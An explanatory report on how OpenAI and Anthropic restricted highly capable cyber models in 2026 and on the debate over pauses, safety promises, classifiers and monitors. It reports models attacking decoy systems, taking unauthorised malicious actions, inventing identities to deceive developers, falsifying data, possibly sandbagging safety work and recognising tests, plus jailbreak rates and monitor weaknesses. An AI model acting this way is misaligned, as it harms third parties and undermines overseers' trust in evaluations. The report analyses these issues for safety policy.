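OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later. OpenAI had to show that attackers would struggle to misuse the model and that it was unlikely to attack anything on its own initiative.

OpenAI's headline figure on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This overstates Astra's advantage, because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. In the biology version of the test, Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, a gap nobody would expect in ordinary use. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

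About one in 12 of the cyber jailbreaks still got past Astra's refusals. These tests ran without the classifiers that the released product uses, so the complete system should block more. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of the complete system that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new techniques that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

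The main evidence about Astra's own behaviour was the test with decoy systems, which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked about 56% of the time and Astra never attacked. OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident and used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. The result is encouraging, but the test used only two planted services in one unusual kind of task, and OpenAI warns that zero attacks there doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

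A test by the UK AI Security Institute is a good reason to take that warning seriously. The institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, much as in the real incidents. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. Across the tests, it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced its actions.

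The favourable results are also weaker evidence because Astra may have known it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The decline in Astra's monitorability also makes it harder to assess its alignment by reading its reasoning. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

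The tests are good evidence that Astra misbehaves less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. They are much weaker evidence that it is safe enough, because Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but comparing Astra with the previous model isn't enough to show that.

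### Restrictions after Astra's release

OpenAI sold Astra widely but kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities for vetted users. A small group of testers had access to them first, and OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In the company's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a security flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. On tasks involving authorised attacks on a client's systems, the standard version completed 7.4% and the Daybreak Blue version 76.9%.

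A defender without special access therefore loses nearly all of Astra's value for this work. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of the demonstration tasks, so defenders mostly lost the chance to use a stronger model, not capability they already had.

Biologists also faced more blocks. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, so the share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half.

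OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for signs that it was exceeding its instructions when customers used it with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power required as significant but gives no figure. When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task that a company runs through the API, the interface for outside software, simply stops. The monitor runs while the agent is working, so the agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can't connect separate steps into a complete record or pause the conversation automatically.

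Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before OpenAI staff can use them, and their use is restricted at first. The company does not apply its full set of protections to every new model. In late September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity, with the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6.1 Terra, the second model rated Critical, did get Astra's protections, so OpenAI was able to reuse safeguards that resulted from the summer delay.

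### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar problem in April, when Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be far better than earlier Claude models at finding and exploiting security flaws by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later made generally available. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, safeguards that were adequate for a model like Opus would have had to stop far more capable attacks.

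Limiting the model to selected partners removed most of the opportunity for outsiders to misuse it, but could not protect Anthropic if the model misbehaved on the company's own computers. Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write code, generate data and work on training and security, some of it with little human supervision. Anthropic considered the overall risk from misaligned actions very low, though higher than for its previous models. It left outside use out of that assessment because so few customers had access.

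Restricting outside use took hardly any computing power, but Anthropic presumably gave up a good deal of revenue, and defenders outside the programme had to manage without the model. The restriction lasted about nine weeks before Anthropic found a way to sell a comparable model more widely. On 9 June, it released a slightly more capable successor in two forms.

### The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5

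Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5, the public version, has the extra classifiers. When the classifiers flag a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Software that calls Fable 5 through the standard API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. Mythos 5 initially went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, and the company was preparing similar access for vetted biologists.

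The cyber safeguard follows the cascade design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It flagged all but three of 410 runs of an exploit-writing test, on average after 27 of the 300 turns allowed, although a short attack could conceivably finish before then. A flagged user can still use Opus 4.8, which achieved about half as many steps towards a working attack as Mythos 5 did. The safeguard is therefore meant to keep Fable 5 from giving attackers more help than Anthropic's existing public model does, which is a standard based on marginal risk.

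In biology, Anthropic had good evidence that the underlying model could replace some scarce expertise. It paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and had each pair design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without an expert in plant disease did better than all three pairs that had one. Anthropic blocked advanced biology research in Fable 5 but acknowledged that a sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. The classifiers and customer vetting would not stop a thief who ran the model elsewhere.

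Blocking let Anthropic earn money from Fable 5 straight away, but it shifted part of the burden to users. The classifiers also covered dual-use work, meaning tasks that help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 for such work, with special access for verified security professionals. To launch Fable sooner, Anthropic made the classifiers broad and hard to evade, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Customers therefore had to accept extra false positives in exchange for the earlier launch.

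The fallback affected biologists and chemists most, since it applied to few sessions overall but to most requests in their fields. Blocks later fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which suggests that more than half of the older system's blocks were avoidable once Anthropic had time to improve the classifiers. A longer delay in June might have spared users some of those blocks, but they would also have waited longer for the model.

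When Anthropic published its August risk report, it had no plan to release Model 2, the stronger system in the report. A company might keep a model internal because it is dangerous, costs too much to serve, or is only a step towards a better one. The lack of a release plan doesn't show which reason mattered most here, so Model 2 is not a clear case of withholding for safety.

### Anthropic's refusal to pause in August

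Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic had a reasonable basis for a milder response, because its own incidents were smaller and a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through several defences.

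Other evidence supports Anthropic's confidence less well. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts can't show which model was worse without the number of tests each took, but they give little support to the idea that only OpenAI had a problem. Anthropic also disclosed a security-related delay of its own in its prospectus.

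### Temporary delays and permanent costs

The table shows which of the two companies' restrictions ended and which outlasted a release.

| Backstop | Duration | What replaced or accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August | Stricter requirements for its training environment |
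| Delay to Astra's release | Until 3 September | Stronger refusals, classifiers and monitoring of customers' agents |
| Vetted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Continued after release | Blocks for everyone else |
| Partner-only access to Mythos Preview | About nine weeks | A successor with classifiers and a weaker fallback model |
| Vetted access to Mythos 5 | Continued with Mythos 5.2 | Fable, the version with extra safeguards |

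The delays were short partly because both companies had already done some of the work. OpenAI had working monitors that it needed to improve and extend, and Anthropic had published the design for its cascade in January. A company that had to invent replacement safeguards during a pause would probably have waited much longer.

Both companies replaced a backstop with measures that are less demanding at any one moment but have to keep running. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers, so ten weeks of monitoring uses as much as two weeks of that inference. A year of monitoring could therefore use more computing power than a two-week pause would have left idle, although the monitoring lets the research continue and the pause did not. Anthropic's classifiers seem to add much less computation, but they screen mainly for misuse by customers, while OpenAI's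 monitoring follows everything an agent does.

Restrictions on advanced hacking and biology have lasted longer than the delays, probably because they are hard to replace with classifiers. A request to build a working attack can look the same whether it comes from the software's maintainers or from someone who wants to break into it. Vetting gives the developer information that isn't in the request, but somebody has to check each applicant, and defenders who never apply get the weaker service.

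## Arguments for and against depending on a costly backstop

A developer can decide to delay a model when a problem arises, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, or it can promise years ahead to do so and build its safety plan around that promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. Both supporters and critics of depending on a backstop can cite this history.

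### Protection that does not depend on detection

Delaying a model's release prevents customers from misusing it, and delaying its training also prevents it from sabotaging anything. Unlike monitoring, neither delay depends on recognising harmful actions. This is a large advantage when a developer doubts its own tests. Suppose a company believes its monitor catches between 40% and 95% of sabotage attempts and can't narrow the range. If the model makes 100 attempts a year, the monitor will miss between five and 60. Holding the model back prevents all of them, whatever the monitor's true catch rate.

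However, a delay only postpones the developer's dependence on detection unless it finds better evidence in the meantime. The developer eventually has to end the delay, and it will probably make that decision using the tests and monitors it doubted. OpenAI released Astra based partly on tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

A delay also has to cover the activity that creates the risk. Withholding a model from customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model would still have been running inside the company. A backstop that covers training and internal use protects against much more, but it delays the company's research as well as its sales.

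### Time to build cheaper measures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Opponents of a pause used to ask what anyone would do with the extra time, which he thinks was a good objection in 2023 but is a bad one now. He compares aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models were barely capable of deception or cheating. Researchers can learn far more from current models.

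Anthropic's own delay is much shorter. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gives it an extra six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

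Six weeks is enough time to reassign staff and secure some computers, but not to do the research that might settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of how much AI helps people with biology, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a first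 small step and an experiment. Two weeks is long enough to run a standard set of tests on a new model, but probably not to fix any problems found.

### A promise that forces investment

A promise to delay a launch until a filter works may be most useful before any delay occurs, because it gives people in every department a reason to help finish the filter. Anthropic reports that its first policy worked this way for chemical and biological weapons. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, and it put the standard into effect at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

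Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, agrees that the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a promise to meet. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities. But he thinks a promise forces progress only when the target is ambitious and achievable. The next set of safeguards had to withstand state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to meet that requirement without slowing development drastically. In his account, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

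### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

If only one developer adopts a costly backstop, it may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies this argument to the company's earlier promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the risk from all developers together. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

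Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade rivals and governments to act together. But its models' results in tests of biological knowledge were ambiguous. Such results could justify extra caution at one company but were unlikely to persuade a competitor. Anthropic found that political priorities had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

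Security is a clear example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to afford. RAND's five-level scale describes how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 criminal groups. GovAI describes level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Level 5 should stop the most capable institutions even when the theft is one of their top priorities. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from the national security community.

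Anthropic recommends security near level 4 to the industry but does not promise it. It points out that an agreement would make security cheaper, because developers under credible shared rules would not need to guard their weights against one another, only against those outside the agreement.

Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. It later broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

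### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models past its threshold for automated research. One covers the case where Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the other covers the case where all its rivals have strong safeguards. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the company warned in a 2 November stock market filing that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, the company indicated that the threshold should count as already reached.

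Even then, the promises probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic counts as being in the lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The other promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival at that level. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm.

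Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this does not commit it to pause. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which is a useful check on the chief executive.

### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of broken promises

Karnofsky's general argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good binding promises about AI years ahead. A bad promise can make a company spend heavily on something that barely reduces risk, or lead its staff to follow the wording and ignore the purpose. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he expects expensive measures that achieve little to turn people against safety work in general.

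Karnofsky also worried about the effect on Anthropic's judgement. If the company admitted that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause, so it had a strong reason to conclude that no model had. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. He accepts that a pause by one company could someday be right, but in the politics of early 2026 he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and help rivals raise money and recruit.

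thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. His complaint concerns the people who had relied on it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were, and was not saying they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that Anthropic's statements made the promises look firmer than they were and that this showed poor judgement.

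According to thezvi, only public anger enforced the promise, so Anthropic can't reasonably treat that anger as a reason to make fewer promises. He expects the episode to make trust between laboratories and governments harder, and he wants Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things, not that it is committed to them. In a later post, he calls the new policy a plan of action. Habryka also wants Anthropic held to account, but he thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. Both parts of his view seem correct, because a company can be right to drop a promise it should never have made and still deserve to lose some trust.

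In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe reacting negatively at first to Anthropic dropping its promise, then becoming more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even if that was false. They preferred the third option, but they still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise. They also fear that rivals will drop similar promises without becoming more transparent.

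Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. This is probably the most useful idea in the debate, because a company has little reason to break a promise that is easy to keep, and an outside reviewer could readily check a staffing figure.

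Anthropic replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals on 6 October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. This is some evidence that a company can make progress without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic already had a method in mind when it set the goal. The protections it planned for the automated research threshold are less encouraging. In August, thezvi thought they were far from finished, and by November the company was treating the threshold as reached.

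### What happens when a promise becomes expensive

Sceptics had long predicted that AI companies would abandon burdensome promises as soon as the promises constrained them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, can recall only one exception. Anthropic's change partly fits the prediction, because its leaders thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. But Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and Anthropic made it before any model had made a decision necessary.

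Developers can change their thresholds as well as their promises. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that its automated research threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. The company may have had good reasons, since it was trying to identify the point at which AI progress starts to speed up further progress. It still crossed the threshold soon afterward.

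There is also evidence that companies sometimes keep burdensome safety commitments. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when its framework called for it, although a delay of weeks is a much easier test than the years of pausing that Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy. Companies also take burdensome measures that no promise requires. In an exchange that thezvi describes, Amodei listed Anthropic's delay of Mythos and its strict biology filters among several expensive choices. He was answering critic Nathan Calvin's list of retreats, which included the withdrawn promise.

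### A backstop that nobody knows to use

A promise to stop when something goes wrong protects people only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 60% of serious warning signs in time, staff report 80% of those to someone with the authority to act, and managers pause in 90% of the cases they hear about. The company then pauses in response to about 43% of serious warning signs (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even if pausing always prevents the harm, the backstop fails more often than it works. Most of the failures come from the cheap monitoring, whose weaknesses the backstop was supposed to make up for.

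A promise to halt releases after a safety incident can fail if the developer doesn't detect the incident. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who wrote to Anthropic demanding more information, notes that by the company's own account one test incident in April went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began the review that found it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, before it found the incident, so a promise to halt releases after any such incident would not have stopped them.

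At OpenAI, by contrast, a team had noticed some of the agents' messages well before the break-in. A better detector might not have helped much, and the company needed a rule about whom to tell when someone noticed such messages.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The objection is strong because the decision to stop depends on the company's belief, which in turn depends on tests that are becoming less informative.

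A developer can avoid part of the problem by choosing a trigger that doesn't require an alarm. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins whenever it finishes training a frontier model, even if every test looks fine. A company could also hold back every model until it has made a strong argument that the model is safe. Missed warnings would then do less damage, because the company would need more than an absence of warnings to proceed. The company would still have to judge the argument honestly, and it would face many delays that later turned out to be unnecessary.

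### Neglected layers and lost benefits

A backstop can make managers complacent. If they expect to be able to restrict a model, they may put less effort into the classifier that would otherwise have to protect it. Restricting Mythos Preview to partners did not remove the need for other safeguards, since a few contractors still got access to it without the biology classifiers.

Karnofsky suspects that the old policy distorted security work in a similar way, by focusing effort on preventing the theft of model weights at the expense of ordinary precautions. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although Amodei says AI is finding problems on this scale across the industry. The evidence doesn't show that backstops generally cause neglect, and the promise to pause also drove Anthropic to build its classifiers. A developer could limit the danger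 by testing its everyday safeguards as if the backstop didn't exist.

Delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a model would bring society $5 billion of benefits a year, a six-week delay forgoes about $580 million. On a simple calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, or the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 0.006 percentage points. People who fear the worst outcomes will therefore accept delays that others consider wasteful.

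Withholding a model may hurt defenders the most, because Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for stopping attackers who use it. Withholding gives defenders time to prepare, unless attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, in which case it mainly hurts the people trying to repair their software. Restricted access is a reasonable compromise when the developer can expand it quickly. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

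### Correcting the model whenever a check fires

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the main alternative in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubts that researchers will learn in time how to predict whether a given training method will make a model safe. For early systems about as capable as human experts, he would instead rely on about half a dozen imperfect and largely independent checks, such as adversarial testing, examination of the model's internal signals, and monitoring after release.

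When a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the later stages of training and reruns them with changes, repeating this until the model no longer triggers the checks. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It found signs of cheating on coding tasks in partly trained versions and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

Bowman warns that repeating the process can select for models that evade the checks. He adds that the danger depends on how common misaligned models are to begin with. Suppose each attempt has a chance *a* of producing a safe model, safe models always pass, and an unsafe model passes with probability *e*. The chance that a model is unsafe even though it passed is

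(1 − *a*)*e* / ((1 − *a*)*e* + *a*)

If the checks miss 1% of unsafe models and half of all attempts produce safe ones, this chance is about 1%. If only one attempt in 100 produces a safe model, it is about 50% with the same checks. A developer whose tenth attempt finally passes should worry much more than one whose first attempt does, because nine failures are evidence that safe models are rare. The fixes may also raise *e* if they train the model to evade the checks without improving its behaviour.

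The proposal depends on the developer noticing failures. Casar quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. This supports Bowman's view that known methods can detect dangerous behaviour, because the evidence was available. But Anthropic's routine monitoring missed the incidents for months, so it couldn't prompt a correction during that time. Failures shared across layers threaten this plan as much as they threaten any other layered plan.

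Bowman's approach doesn't remove the need for delay, either. He accepts that each correction might mean throwing away much of an expensive training run, and that the approach works only if rivals and regulators leave the developer enough time. If the model kept failing in the same way, the developer would have to change its plans. He also expects the approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. The approach is a good way to use many cheap measures while they work, but a developer that adopts it should still know how long it could wait.

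### The size of a lead and rules for everyone

How long a developer can wait depends partly on its lead. Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The extra year Amodei would like could use up the whole lead over China. thezvi thinks the real lead is larger. Both he and Amodei favour restricting China's access to chips, which would make a longer delay safer.

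Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two identical developers. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
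| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Each developer gains one point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. If a law imposed a 2-point penalty on racing, slowing down would become the better choice whatever the other did. Karnofsky doubts that the real situation fits this model, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. A company that expects to win might prefer a race even to a mutual slowdown. It would refuse a voluntary agreement, and only an enforceable rule could slow it.

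Several developers say they want coordination. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports OpenAI's view that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down after his September essay.

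Developers give up much less by endorsing a measure than by accepting a delay. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay in November went further. In April, thezvi had promised to say he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei says the delays have been costly, but six weeks is probably too short to settle whether thezvi was wrong.

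Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating, and outside evaluators can't confirm that a training run has stopped unless they can see it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. According to thezvi, neither has fully done so, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei now wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and let regulators block the work if the risks were unacceptable. Such a law would answer much of the argument about losing ground, at least among American companies, and the required assessment would give regulators a chance to act before there was any warning of danger. Regulators would still need tests that could identify unacceptable risks. Unless the rules also covered China, American companies could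 wait only as long as their lead allowed.
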